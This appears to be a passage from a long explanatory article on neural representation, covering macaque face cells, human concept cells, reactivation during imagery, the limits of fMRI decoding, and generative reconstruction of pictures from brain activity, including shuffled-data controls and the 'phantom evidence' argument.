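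There is already evidence that the code depends on more than the picture. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She et al., 2024) compared monkeys' responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces in AM and in two regions close to memory structures, the perirhinal cortex and the temporal pole. Later in the response, cells fired less on average to familiar faces, but their firing still varied greatly from one familiar face to another. Early firing followed much the same preferred axis for both kinds of face, while later firing to familiar faces followed a different one. Responses to two faces that are close together in face space can therefore follow different axes if the monkey has seen only one of them before.

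A tuning curve measured with only strangers' faces or only familiar faces would miss this. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who was not involved in the work on switching, told The Transmitter that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to selected stimuli. That seems right for faces. Tuning is still useful, because each axis predicted firing well within its own period, but a claim about what a cell is tuned to now has to specify a time and a context.

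### What "face cell" can still mean

In the weakest sense of the term, a face cell is a neuron that fires more on average to faces than to the other things an experimenter has shown it. Thousands of recordings support this use of the term, which doesn't explain why the neuron fires. Which neurons count also depends on the threshold researchers set. Shi and colleagues required a *d*′ of only 0.2, far below the averages in the study with natural scenes, but only just over half of the cells they recorded in the face patches ML and AM qualified. They also found isolated face-selective neurons outside the face patches, so being in a face patch is neither sufficient nor necessary for a neuron to be a face cell.

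The switch suggests a stronger definition of a face cell, as a member of a population that changes its code when the animal sees a face. If the axes of many cells reverse, the cells that fired most to a picture early on should be among those that fire least later. Shi and colleagues turned this into a score for single pictures, so nobody has to sort the pictures into faces and other objects beforehand. Human and monkey faces scored high, dogs' faces gave mixed results, and illusory faces scored lower. The definition is still imprecise, since 38% of the ML cells did not clearly reverse.

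"Face cell" is misleading if it suggests that the cell fires only to faces, that its firing rate identifies a person, or that it follows one rule for every picture throughout its response. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the evidence shows high sensitivity to faces but limited specificity, and the specificity changes within a fifth of a second. The name also doesn't settle what the firing represents. If a cell responds to a hat above a body, the response could be an error, or it could correctly represent a feature that hats and heads share. Which it is depends on what determines the content of the cell's activity.

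## Human neurons that respond to one person, and neurons reused in imagination

Face cells in macaques respond to many faces, and how strongly they fire depends on how each face looks. Some neurons deeper in the human temporal lobe seem to respond to who the person is. Such a neuron fires to very different photographs of the same person and to that person's written name. These neurons, called concept cells, are in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe. This region contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, and people need it to form new memories of events.

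The idea goes back to 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues described a neuron in an epilepsy patient that fired in response to varied photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to photographs of the other people they showed. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) report in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that neurons in this region also respond to her written and spoken name.

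### How researchers find a concept cell

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 17 epilepsy patients over a day and a night. In the morning they showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, six times each, then picked up to 12 that seemed to make some neuron fire and made a simple story from them. In the evening they showed the chosen pictures again, along with the written names, and then the patient learned the story.

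Niediek and colleagues recorded 1,415 units. A unit here is a recorded source of spikes, not an element of an artificial network. For 756 units, the spikes seemed to come from one neuron, and for the other 659, they seemed to come from a few neurons that the researchers could not separate. In the evening or the next morning, 339 units responded to at least one picture. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one picture, which left 314 selective units. Only the 86 selective units that responded to both the picture and the name counted as concept cells.

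The printed name is a much harder test than a second photograph because it has almost nothing visible in common with a picture of the person's face. The 228 units that failed it may have been responding to something in the picture. In the amygdala, 43% of selective units passed, compared with 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area where many neurons respond to scenes.

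### Why a concept cell is not a grandmother cell

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one person, such as your grandmother, and is the only neuron the brain uses to recognise her. Calling a neuron a concept cell is the weaker claim that it responded to one person in several forms and to nothing else in the test. Other neurons may respond to the same person, and the neuron may also respond to untested things.

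Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people, places and kinds of object (a round number, for illustration only) and that the test shows pictures of 125 of them, chosen at random. This leaves 9,875 concepts untested. The table gives the chances for neurons that respond to different numbers of the 10,000 concepts.

| Concepts that drive the neuron | Responds to none of the 125 | Responds to exactly one | Responds to more than one |
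|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 78% | 20% | 3% |
| 80 | 36% | 37% | 26% |

Among neurons driven by 80 concepts, 58% of those that respond to any test picture respond to exactly one. An experimenter could mistake each of these for a one-person neuron, even though 79 other concepts also drive it. Even a neuron driven by 370 concepts has about a 5% chance of responding to at most one picture.

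The first row also bears on whether grandmother cells are common. If every neuron responded to a single concept, 125 random pictures would include the right one for only about 18 of 1,415 units, but Niediek and colleagues found 339 that responded. The comparison is rough because it depends on the assumed 10,000 and some units combined several neurons. Concept cells also tend to respond to familiar things, so pictures chosen to suit the patient would get responses from more of them. One unit responded to "Professor Elger", for example, and a C. E. Elger is among the study's authors. Still, the most natural explanation is that a typical neuron of this kind responds to a fair number of things, most of which the test left out. Niediek and colleagues also note that any of the units that did not respond might have turned out to be a concept cell if tested with the right picture.

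### A concept or a region of visual space

Quian Quiroga argues that these neurons carry an abstract code for concepts, which the brain uses to build memories of events. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the code as sparse and without perceptual detail. In their view, a group of concept cells points to other parts of the cortex that store the details of a person's face or voice. These groups can overlap. For example, a neuron that fires for one friend may begin to fire for another after you meet both at a party. This is another difference between concept cells and grandmother cells.

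Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, propose a competing account based on vision, in which a medial temporal neuron fires to any picture that falls in one bounded region of a visual feature space. Unlike a macaque face cell, whose firing keeps rising along its preferred axis, such a region neuron does not fire to pictures outside that region.

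To test this, Cao and colleagues showed patients 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories such as cats, bread and furniture. They first recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, which corresponds roughly to the macaque's inferotemporal cortex. Electrode contacts there pick up many neurons at once, and the recorded activity varied along axes. The team used those axes to build a two-dimensional map of the photographs, with one dimension running from natural to artificial things and the other separating living from nonliving things. They then plotted on this map the firing of 928 single medial temporal neurons from 20 patients, and shuffled the data 1,000 times to see which clusters of strong responses could have arisen by chance.

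Cao and colleagues found a region of unusually strong firing in 106 of the 928 neurons (11%). A typical region contained 20 to 30 photographs from 10 to 15 categories. At the 5% significance level they use elsewhere in the study, about 46 neurons would pass such a test by chance. The group result is therefore solid, but a large share of the 106 may not be region neurons. An earlier study, *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, reported a region code in recordings from 3,173 neurons across four experiments and confirmed it with new pictures.

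The two accounts predict different responses from a neuron that fires to photographs of one actor:

| Test | Concept code | Region code |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's written name | Fires | No visual reason to fire |
| A stranger who looks like the actor | Stays silent | Fires |
| A colleague of the actor who looks quite different | May fire, if the patient links the two | Stays silent |
| The patient learns to link the actor with a new picture | May begin to fire to the new picture | No change |

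The 86 units that responded to names support the concept code, as does an experiment that Arruda and Quian Quiroga review. In that experiment, medial temporal neurons that responded to one picture began responding to a second soon after the patient learned to associate the two. In about half of the cases, the neurons responded as quickly to the second picture as to the first. If the second picture had merely reminded the patient of the first, the response to it should have been slower.

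Arruda and Quian Quiroga also show a neuron that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It fired to Dolph Lundgren too, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men appeared in *Rocky* films. They take this as a sign of a learned association between two people, not of a category such as "characters in *Rocky*". But one neuron's responses to three actors can't show which explanation is right, because Mr. T and Lundgren both played opponents of Stallone's character, and the neuron could have been responding to that narrower category.

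They are sceptical of the visual account, and object that a study of "feature neurons" in the hippocampus and amygdala showed each picture only once and used a lenient criterion for counting a response. They add that some of the neurons took 438 milliseconds to respond, long enough for the patient to have recognised the person and begun to remember things about them. Cao and colleagues also showed each photograph only once, although they pooled 20 to 30 neighbouring photographs, which makes the noise in any one response matter less. Timing is a greater problem for their study, because they counted spikes from 250 to 1,250 milliseconds after each photograph appeared, which leaves plenty of time for memory to contribute.

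The two accounts are hard to distinguish mainly because things with similar meanings tend to look alike. On Cao and colleagues' map, photographs from one category cluster together, so a neuron that responds to animals as a concept would also seem to respond to a region of the map. Only pictures that are similar in looks but not in meaning, or the reverse, like the stranger and the colleague in the table, can distinguish the accounts, and the same neuron would have to be tested with both. Even the name test is inconclusive, because reading a name may lead the patient to picture the face. A neuron that responded to the name as fast as to the photograph would be hard to explain that way.

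Each account may be right about the neurons it describes, because the two methods could easily pick out different neurons from the same tissue. Concept-cell researchers keep the pictures that make a neuron respond, and often use pictures of people the patient knows. Cao and colleagues used photographs of ordinary things and kept the neurons that responded to a cluster of them.

### Whether the response survives a change of task

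If a neuron stands for one concept, it should keep doing so when the person turns to something else. The concept cells in the story experiment kept responding to the same concepts over a day. Niediek and colleagues show neurons that responded to the same picture in the morning, in the evening and again the next morning. But the patients were doing the same thing each time, looking at pictures on a screen.

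Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, recorded the same neurons during two very different tasks. Five patients first watched a series of pictures and pressed a key when one repeated. They then played a video game in which they walked along a virtual beach, opened four treasure chests one after another, and tried to remember where each object had been. In the version of the first task that used pictures of objects, 69 of 565 neurons responded to pictures in general. Of these 69, 17 (25%) fired at different rates in the game depending on which chest the patient was heading for, compared with 14% of all 565 neurons.

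So some neurons that respond to pictures in one setting track order in another. The evidence is limited, because in the version with famous faces the overlap was no greater than chance. The 69 neurons also responded to pictures of any kind, so the finding does not show that a neuron selective for one person changes what it responds to. But it does show that an experiment with a single task can miss much of what a neuron does. The learned associations are more direct evidence that selective neurons change, because after learning, those neurons responded to pictures that had not drawn a response before.

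### Neurons reused in imagination

In the story experiment, these neurons also responded when no picture was on the screen. When patients recalled the story, they named each item before its picture appeared. During the five seconds before the picture, selective units in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the item was the unit's preferred one. An observer can infer that a person has come to mind only when firing rises above the background rate, because concept cells in the hippocampus fired about twice a second on average while the patients were awake, and nearly as often in deep sleep.

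In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (*Science*, April 2026), Varun Wadia, Doris Tsao, Ueli Rutishauser and their colleagues looked for the same thing in the visual cortex. According to the Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026), they recorded nearly 1,000 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of 16 epilepsy patients, who looked at 500 pictures of everyday things. The team described each picture by its position along 50 dimensions of an object space built from AlexNet. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures fitted an axis code, as in macaques. That share depends on the sample and the criteria, and in his doctoral thesis, *How we imagine* (2024), based on 12 patients, Wadia put it at a little under 60%.

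Smithsonian magazine's *We Use Many of the Same Brain Cells* reports that six of the patients then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects they had seen. About 40% of the axis-tuned neurons became active again, with the same preferences as before. If 80% of the visually responsive neurons were axis-tuned and 40% of those became active again, roughly a third of the visually responsive neurons (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) used the axis code for both seeing and imagining. The team also used the code learned from seeing to guess which object a patient was imagining. The guesses were right or close, such as a pot instead of a teacup in one case.

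Earlier fMRI studies found that seeing and imagining activate the same areas. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, point out that those areas could still contain separate neurons for seeing and imagining. They add that the visual code explained activity during imagery better than a code based on meaning. They think 40% is probably a lower bound, because noisy recordings hide some of the overlap.

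### What activity without the object adds

A neuron's response to a picture is weak evidence of representation because the picture is present and can cause the response. When a patient closes their eyes and imagines a saxophone they saw earlier, light from the saxophone can't explain the firing. The brain has put the neurons into something like the state that seeing the saxophone produced, because the patient is thinking about a saxophone. The ability to stand for something absent is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by representation, and smoke alarms and tree rings don't have it.

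The team recorded the activity of these neurons but did not change it, so the result does not show whether the patient's imagining depends on them. The image could depend on other cells, with the reactivation as a side effect. Fleming and Dijkstra point to people with aphantasia, who report no mental images but can activate similar brain areas. The same code may be active in them but unreadable by later areas, or the code itself may differ slightly. A decoder could distinguish seen objects from imagined ones using only a few of the recorded neurons, but nobody knows whether the brain uses that difference to distinguish them.

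Wadia and colleagues take the reactivation as evidence that the brain contains a generative model that can turn an idea such as "flower" into a detailed image. Tsao told the Simons Foundation that AI systems which draw a picture from a written prompt use "the same computational process". That claim goes beyond the recordings, which show the pattern that appears during imagery but not how the brain produces it. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) notes that the team is still looking for the signal that triggers it. Concept cells are one candidate source, since they fire during recall and, according to Quian Quiroga, point to where visual detail is stored. The patients were also recalling flat, still pictures they had already seen, so retrieving a stored pattern would give the same result as generating a new one. A test with objects a patient had never seen could distinguish the two.

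What the activity represents is also uncertain. One axis-tuned neuron cannot identify an object, so its firing may represent a shape or a texture, and it may take many such neurons together to represent a saxophone. The pot and the teacup show the difficulty. The patient may have pictured a pot-like cup, which the neurons represented correctly. The neurons may have misrepresented the cup the patient pictured. Or the neurons may have represented the cup correctly and the researchers' decoder made the mistake.

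## What decoding shows and what it does not

The decoder that predicted a pot instead of a teacup was a statistical tool that researchers fitted to recordings, and the brain may contain nothing that works the same way. Many claims about what brain areas represent rest on decoding and on the assumption that an area represents whatever researchers can decode from it.

### A decoding experiment, step by step

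Suppose researchers want to know whether activity in V1 differs between stripes that tilt left and stripes that tilt right. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an experiment of this kind. With invented numbers, it goes as follows:

1. A volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner and sees each tilt 100 times. The researchers choose 300 voxels in V1, so each trial gives a pattern of 300 numbers.
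2. They set aside 40 of the 200 trials for testing and keep 160 for training.
3. On the training trials, an algorithm looks for a weight for each voxel, so that the weighted sum of the 300 numbers is above a threshold for left tilts and below it for right tilts. The weights and the threshold make up a linear classifier.
4. The researchers apply the classifier to the 40 test trials and count how many it labels correctly.
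5. They compare the score with chance, which is 50%. A score of 26 out of 40 is 65%, and coin tosses would do at least as well only about 4% of the time.

Researchers usually repeat the procedure with different test trials until each trial has been a test trial once, then average the scores. The classifier needs to be tested on trials it wasn't trained on because, with 300 weights to adjust and only 160 training trials, it can separate the training trials perfectly even if the activity is pure noise.

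The classifier can succeed even when a region's average activity is the same in both conditions. If two voxels have values of 3 and 1 for left tilts, and 1 and 3 for right tilts, their average is always 2. But the classifier can use the first value minus the second, which is positive for left tilts and negative for right ones.

An encoding model works in the opposite direction and predicts neural activity from features of the stimulus. The formula for face cells, *r* = **c** · **f**, is an encoding model. Researchers can also use such a model to decode. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kay and colleagues built a model that predicted each voxel's value from the features of a photograph. To identify which of 1,000 new photographs a person was looking at, researchers can predict the pattern for each one and choose the photograph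 whose predicted pattern is closest to the recorded one.

An encoding model's errors can reveal a missing feature that a decoder's score does not. The hypothetical neuron fired at 40 spikes per second to a bright face, 30 to a dim face, and 10 or 5 to a house. A decoder would identify faces without error, but its score would not show that lighting also affects the firing rate. An encoding model that contained only the category would predict 35 spikes per second for every face and be wrong by 5 each time.

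### Faces, shoes and the area that prefers faces

*Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* (Gessell, Geib and De Brigard) traces this use of fMRI patterns back to *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001). Until then, researchers had mostly looked for the area that responded most strongly to a category. Some regarded one such area, the fusiform face area on the underside of the human temporal lobe, as a module devoted to faces.

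Haxby and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. They split each person's data into odd and even scanner runs and correlated the patterns from one half with those from the other, without training a classifier. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from even runs correlated better with the chair pattern from odd runs than with the shoe pattern. Identification was correct in 96% of comparisons between two categories, against 50% by chance.

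When they then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the small region that responded most to faces, they could identify what people were looking at 83% of the time. Simple features of the photographs, such as brightness, did not seem to explain the results, because in older data the patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs matched those for line drawings of them. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representations of faces and objects overlap and are spread widely over this part of the cortex.

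The results show convincingly that voxels that respond most to faces also contain information about objects, but not that the brain uses those voxels to recognise objects. Haxby and colleagues themselves noted that if every part of this cortex contributes to recognising everything, it is hard to explain why some people lose the ability to recognise individual faces after brain damage but can still recognise other things.

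Results of this kind also fit more than one account of how the cortex is organised. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial model on six categories of photographs and analysed the activity of its object-encoding layer in the same way as brain data. The results were consistent with both those of Haxby and colleagues and those of a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher, although the two studies had seemed to contradict each other. If one mechanism can produce both sets of results, neither set can establish how the brain is organised.

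Another problem is that the experimenter chooses the categories. Gessell and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate living things from nonliving ones. By coincidence, all the living things in her pictures are small and all the nonliving ones are large. A colleague who relabels the same data "small" and "large" gets the same accuracy. A new experiment with large animals and small tools could separate these two categories, but other categories might still coincide. The same problem arises with real data. Later studies found that activity in the region Haxby and colleagues examined also varies with an object's real-life size and whether it is animate. The pattern for a bottle may therefore carry information about bottles, or about small, inanimate things in general.

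### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the name "decoder's dictum" for the principle that decoding some information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They found it stated or implied in research papers and reviews that cover fMRI, recordings from single cells and recordings from the scalp. Since those papers seldom argue for it, they reconstructed the reasoning:

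1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about which condition was present.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, it must be possible to decode it from their activity, because later parts of the brain have to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about what causes it, in a form that the system can use.
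4. A linear classifier is similar to the brain's own read-out, because a neuron also adds up weighted inputs.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something, the information is in a form that the brain can use, and the activity probably represents it.

This argument depends mostly on the similarity between classifiers and neurons. Researchers distrust complicated, nonlinear classifiers because they can extract information that no single step of read-out in the brain could reach. A good enough one could tell cats from dogs using activity in the retina. Linear classifiers are meant to be a safe choice.

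Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers, too, are "informationally greedy". Training finds whatever weighted sum separates the conditions, regardless of where the difference comes from. A neuron could compute this sum, but that doesn't show that any neuron does. The similarity between a classifier and a neuron is even weaker for fMRI, because no neuron receives a voxel's value as input.

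### Orientation and motion in early visual cortex

The best place to test the dictum is an area where researchers already know what the cells do, such as V1. Cells there that prefer the same orientation sit together in narrow columns. Ritchie and colleagues say these columns are about 2 mm across in people, and a typical voxel is wider. Each voxel should therefore contain cells with different preferences and respond about equally to every orientation, yet linear classifiers decode orientation from V1 well.

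There are several possible explanations for how a classifier can decode the tilt of the stripes from V1. A voxel might happen to contain slightly more cells that prefer one orientation, and the classifier could combine many of these small imbalances. Or the information might come from V1's map of the visual field, where some orientations produce stronger responses at certain positions. Or it might come from the edges of the striped patch, where the activity depends on how the stripes meet the border. In the last two cases, the classifier gets the tilt from where on the map the activity is strongest, and depends little on how the columns are arranged.

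As far as anyone can tell, V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum is right in this case. But it may be right by luck, because the classifier might use a different signal from the one the rest of the brain uses. In an area that researchers understand less well, they would have no way to notice the mismatch.

Decoding is misleading about which brain area matters most for motion. V5, also called MT, is further along the visual pathway than V1 and specialises in motion. Most of its cells respond to a particular direction, whereas fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. If decoding accuracy reflected this specialisation, it would be much higher in V5. But in an experiment by Seymour and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5. A later study found that the fMRI signal in V1 and its neighbours is slightly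 stronger for some directions of motion than for others, depending on the position in the visual field. V5 lacks this bias, which likely explains its lower accuracy.

This also shows that the dictum can fail even for the area with the highest decoding accuracy. Accuracy depends on how large and consistent the differences between voxels are, and the brain does not necessarily rely most on the area where those differences are largest or most consistent.

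### From decoding to behaviour

These objections don't rule out a weaker principle than the dictum. A brain area cannot use information it doesn't contain, so successful decoding shows that one necessary condition for representation holds. It also narrows down where to look for representations. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when combined with other evidence. The disagreement is over how much decoding shows alone.

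Further evidence can come from comparing decoding accuracy when people succeed and fail at a task. In a 2007 study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart in the scanner. The researchers could decode the category of shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could do so only on trials where the person answered correctly. In the early areas, decoding accuracy was no different on correct and incorrect trials. So both regions contained the information, but only the information in the lateral occipital cortex seemed to affect the answers.

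Ritchie and colleagues find this helpful but insufficient. Activity in V1 can predict whether a person sees a certain visual illusion, but few researchers think V1 represents the illusion. Early activity influences later activity, which determines what the person does. A decoder can therefore predict behaviour from an early area even if the brain has to transform the information there before using it.

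They propose using a psychological model to link behaviour to the structure of the activity. A classifier's threshold marks a boundary in the space of patterns, and each pattern lies at some distance from it. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence, has the same kind of boundary. An extension of the theory predicts that people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary. Carlson and Ritchie tested this by asking people to sort pictures into categories, and found that they were faster for pictures whose patterns in the brain data were further from the classifier's boundary. The classifier's accuracy alone could not have provided this test, because a pattern just past the boundary and one far beyond it both count as correct.

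Another version compares distances between brain activity patterns with people's judgements of how similar things are. Sha and colleagues collected such judgements for pictures of animals and objects. In the brain areas where the distances matched the judgements, one dimension accounted for most of the structure. It ran gradually from less to more animate, without a sharp divide between animals and objects. A classifier trained to label the patterns "animate" or "inanimate" would have succeeded on these data without revealing the gradient.

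This is much stronger evidence than accuracy, because a pattern caused by a quirk of the voxels is unlikely to have the same fine structure as people's behaviour. But the evidence is still correlational. If two areas contain the same information in the same arrangement and the brain uses only one of them, the distances in both will predict reaction times. To find out which one the brain uses, researchers have to change the activity in these areas. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that the existing results are not enough to establish what the patterns represent.

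### When decoding fails but the information is there

The dictum's counterpart is that an area doesn't represent something if researchers can't decode it from that area. Face patches are a good place to test this because single-cell recordings have already shown what information they contain. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) applied the same kind of multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) to fMRI data and single-neuron recordings from macaque face patches. The pictures used in the study showed the faces of five men, according to Discover's *Single Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*.

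fMRI patterns from every face patch revealed the direction a face was turned, in agreement with the neurons. They did not reveal whose face it was, although neurons in the patches at the front carried this information very strongly. The contrast was sharpest in the AL patch, where neurons encode both identity and direction. Dubois and colleagues concluded that neurons with similar preferences for identity are too weakly clustered for fMRI to detect.

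A simple calculation shows why clustering matters. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons, and each fires 20 spikes per second in response to the man it prefers and 10 in response to another man.

| | Preferences evenly mixed | Preferences clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that prefer man A | 500 | 900 |
| Neurons that prefer man B | 500 | 100 |
| Total spikes per second when man A appears | 15,000 | 19,000 |
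| Total spikes per second when man B appears | 15,000 | 11,000 |

Every neuron distinguishes the two men equally well in both columns, and a later neuron with the right inputs could read out the identity from either. But when the preferences are evenly mixed, the total is the same for both men, so no analysis of the totals can recover the difference.

The spatial arrangement of neurons can make information hard to decode from fMRI where the neurons carry a great deal of it, and easy to decode where few neurons carry it. Researchers who train linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of artificial networks can avoid this problem because they can read every unit separately. They still can't assume that the network uses what the probe finds.

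### How a generative model turns brain activity into a picture

The classifiers described so far choose from a list of labels. Image reconstruction aims to show what a subject saw, even if no similar picture was in the training data. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the firing rates of single neurons. Most of the recent work on people uses fMRI and generative AI.

Shirakawa and colleagues divide these systems into a translator, a set of features, and a generator. The translator, often a linear regression, predicts the features from brain activity. The features come from an artificial network. Many systems use CLIP, a network trained on pairs of pictures and captions, whose features mostly capture what a picture is of. The generator then produces a picture with those features. It is usually a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps,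 guided by a description. If the generator were a language model, it would produce a sentence instead.

Decoding results can look remarkable. Ozcelik and VanRullen reported results for their system, Brain-Diffuser, on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 fMRI samples per person. When Shirakawa and colleagues ran the system on the same data, most of the pictures it produced had roughly the right layout and content.

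Imagined pictures are harder to decode than seen ones. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed work up to September 2026 and compared published scores for five systems, based on forced choices by human judges. All five scored lower on imagined pictures than on seen ones, by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points, and the best systems for seen pictures were not always the best for imagined ones. Because the scores come from separate publications, Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as a sign of a problem and not as a controlled ranking.

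Every imagery reconstruction in the review that was scored against a picture used fMRI, and the participants were always recalling a picture they had already seen. This leaves open whether a similar method would work for something a person had made up. Such a reconstruction would be hard to score because there is no original to compare it with.

### What the generator can add

A diffusion model produces realistic images whatever its input. Shirakawa and colleagues examined how much of the apparent success came from the generator and how much from the brain activity. They tested Brain-Diffuser and a system by Takagi and Nishimoto on a second dataset, designed so that the test and training pictures came from different categories. Both systems did much worse on it. Given brain activity recorded while people looked at simple geometric shapes, they produced realistic images that looked nothing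 like the shapes. An older, simpler system, iCNN, did well on both datasets. Kamitani's laboratory developed iCNN and collected the second dataset, so the comparison would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

The most striking test used scrambled brain data. For each voxel separately, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled its values among the test pictures, so that the resulting patterns had no connection with what the person had seen. They then followed the procedure that Takagi and Nishimoto had described, which was to generate five images for each test picture and keep the one most similar to it. They still obtained convincing reconstructions. (Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected images in this way.)

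This was possible because many pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset are alike. On a map of their CLIP text features, they fall into about 40 clusters, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and most test pictures closely resemble some in the training set. Any image from the right cluster resembles the target, and five attempts make a lucky match more likely.

Other tests showed that the translator worked mainly as a classifier. In one, the predicted CLIP features were almost always closer to the features of at least one of 8,859 training pictures than to those of the picture the person saw. In another, Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole cluster out of training, such as all the skiing pictures, and checked whether the translator could place pictures from it in the correct cluster. For many clusters the accuracy was zero, compared with 2.5% (1 in 40) expected by chance.

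A common test hides this failure because it checks only whether the predicted features are closer to those of the correct picture than to those of one other picture, chosen at random. Even when the translator had not been trained on the right cluster, it often scored above the 50% expected by chance. For example, a prediction of "surfing" for a skiing picture would pass if the other picture showed a giraffe, because surfing is more like skiing than like a giraffe.

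Shirakawa and colleagues traced the problem to the regression itself. They show that its prediction for a new brain pattern is always a weighted sum of the features of the training pictures:

**ŷ** = *m*₁**y**₁ + *m*₂**y**₂ + … + *m*ₙ**y**ₙ

Here **y**₁ to **y**ₙ are the lists of features for the *n* training pictures, and the weights *m* depend on the brain activity. Suppose there are three features, for animals, vehicles and geometric shapes, and the training set contains only giraffes, with features (1, 0, 0), and aeroplanes, with features (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has the form (*m*₁, *m*₂, 0). If the person looks at a circle, whose features are (0, 0, 1), the third number in the prediction is still zero, whatever the brain activity. The generator then makes a realistic picture from a blend of giraffe and aeroplane features. Shirakawa and colleagues call this limit on the predictions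 output dimension collapse.

The collapse can be avoided. In their simulations, a translator trained on more clusters could predict features for clusters it had never encountered. Miyawaki and colleagues avoided the collapse by decoding images in parts. People looked at grids of 10 × 10 squares, each light or dark, and separate decoders predicted the contrast in each part of the grid. After training on only 400 random grids, the combined decoders could reconstruct crosses and letters, even though about 10³⁰ grids were possible. The reconstructions were crude, but they were much better evidence of what the brain activity contained than a photorealistic image of the right category.

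Systems that rely on CLIP could not show what a person saw even if they translated brain activity into CLIP features perfectly. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the image generators a picture's true features, with no brain data, the output had a similar meaning but did not look like the original. These tests covered two systems from 2023. Newer ones may do better, but a realistic output can't establish that they do.

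### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put a number on how far a convincing picture can mislead. Let *T* mean that the picture carries information from the person's brain activity about what the person saw, and *C* that it looks convincing. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(*C* | *T*) / Pr(*C* | not *T*)

Λ is the probability of a convincing picture if the method works, divided by the probability of one if the brain activity contributes nothing. Multiplying the prior odds that the method works by Λ gives the odds after seeing the picture. If a convincing picture is equally likely either way, Λ is 1 and the picture is no evidence that the method works.

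Observers tend to assume that a match by luck is very unlikely, because there are so many possible pictures. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, an observer imagines a million possible outcomes and treats a match as a one-in-a-million event. But the system can in effect produce only 50 outcomes, so it would match by luck one time in 50. The observer has overstated the evidence by a factor of 1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this excess "phantom evidence" and measure it on a logarithmic scale, as about 14 bits in this case.

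Reporting the best of several analyses makes a lucky match more likely. If researchers try 20 independent analyses, each with a 1/50 chance of a lucky match, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰, or about one in three. The table assumes that a working method gives a convincing picture 90% of the time, and that an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the method works.

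| | Probability of a match by luck | Λ | Probability that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer assumes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 99.999% |
| 50 effective outcomes | 1 in 50 | 45 | 83% |
| 50 effective outcomes, best of 20 analyses | 1 in 3 | 2.7 | 23% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. The factor of 20,000 also depends on how many outcomes the observer has in mind, which is hard to determine. Higher resolution increases the number of imaginable pictures but not the number the system can produce, so sharper images make the illusion stronger, as does more fluent text. The probability of success by luck is more useful than the factor of 20,000 because researchers can measure it.

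### The control that exposes it

The control is to run the procedure on data that lacks the relevant information, such as shuffled brain data, and count how often the output still passes as a success. It has to include every step the researchers took with the real data, such as generating five images and keeping the best. In the example above, a control that left out the selection would put the rate of these successes at 1 in 50, when the true rate is 1 in 3.

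What the control can detect depends on how researchers shuffle the brain data. Shuffling among all the pictures removes all information about the picture, including its category. A system that only recognises "giraffe" and draws a typical one would therefore do better with real data than with shuffled data, and would pass. If researchers shuffle only among pictures of the same category, the category information remains, and this system would do equally well with both. Zhang and colleagues propose a score for how much a reconstruction depends on the brain. The score includes a within-category comparison, but they have not yet validated it on independent data.

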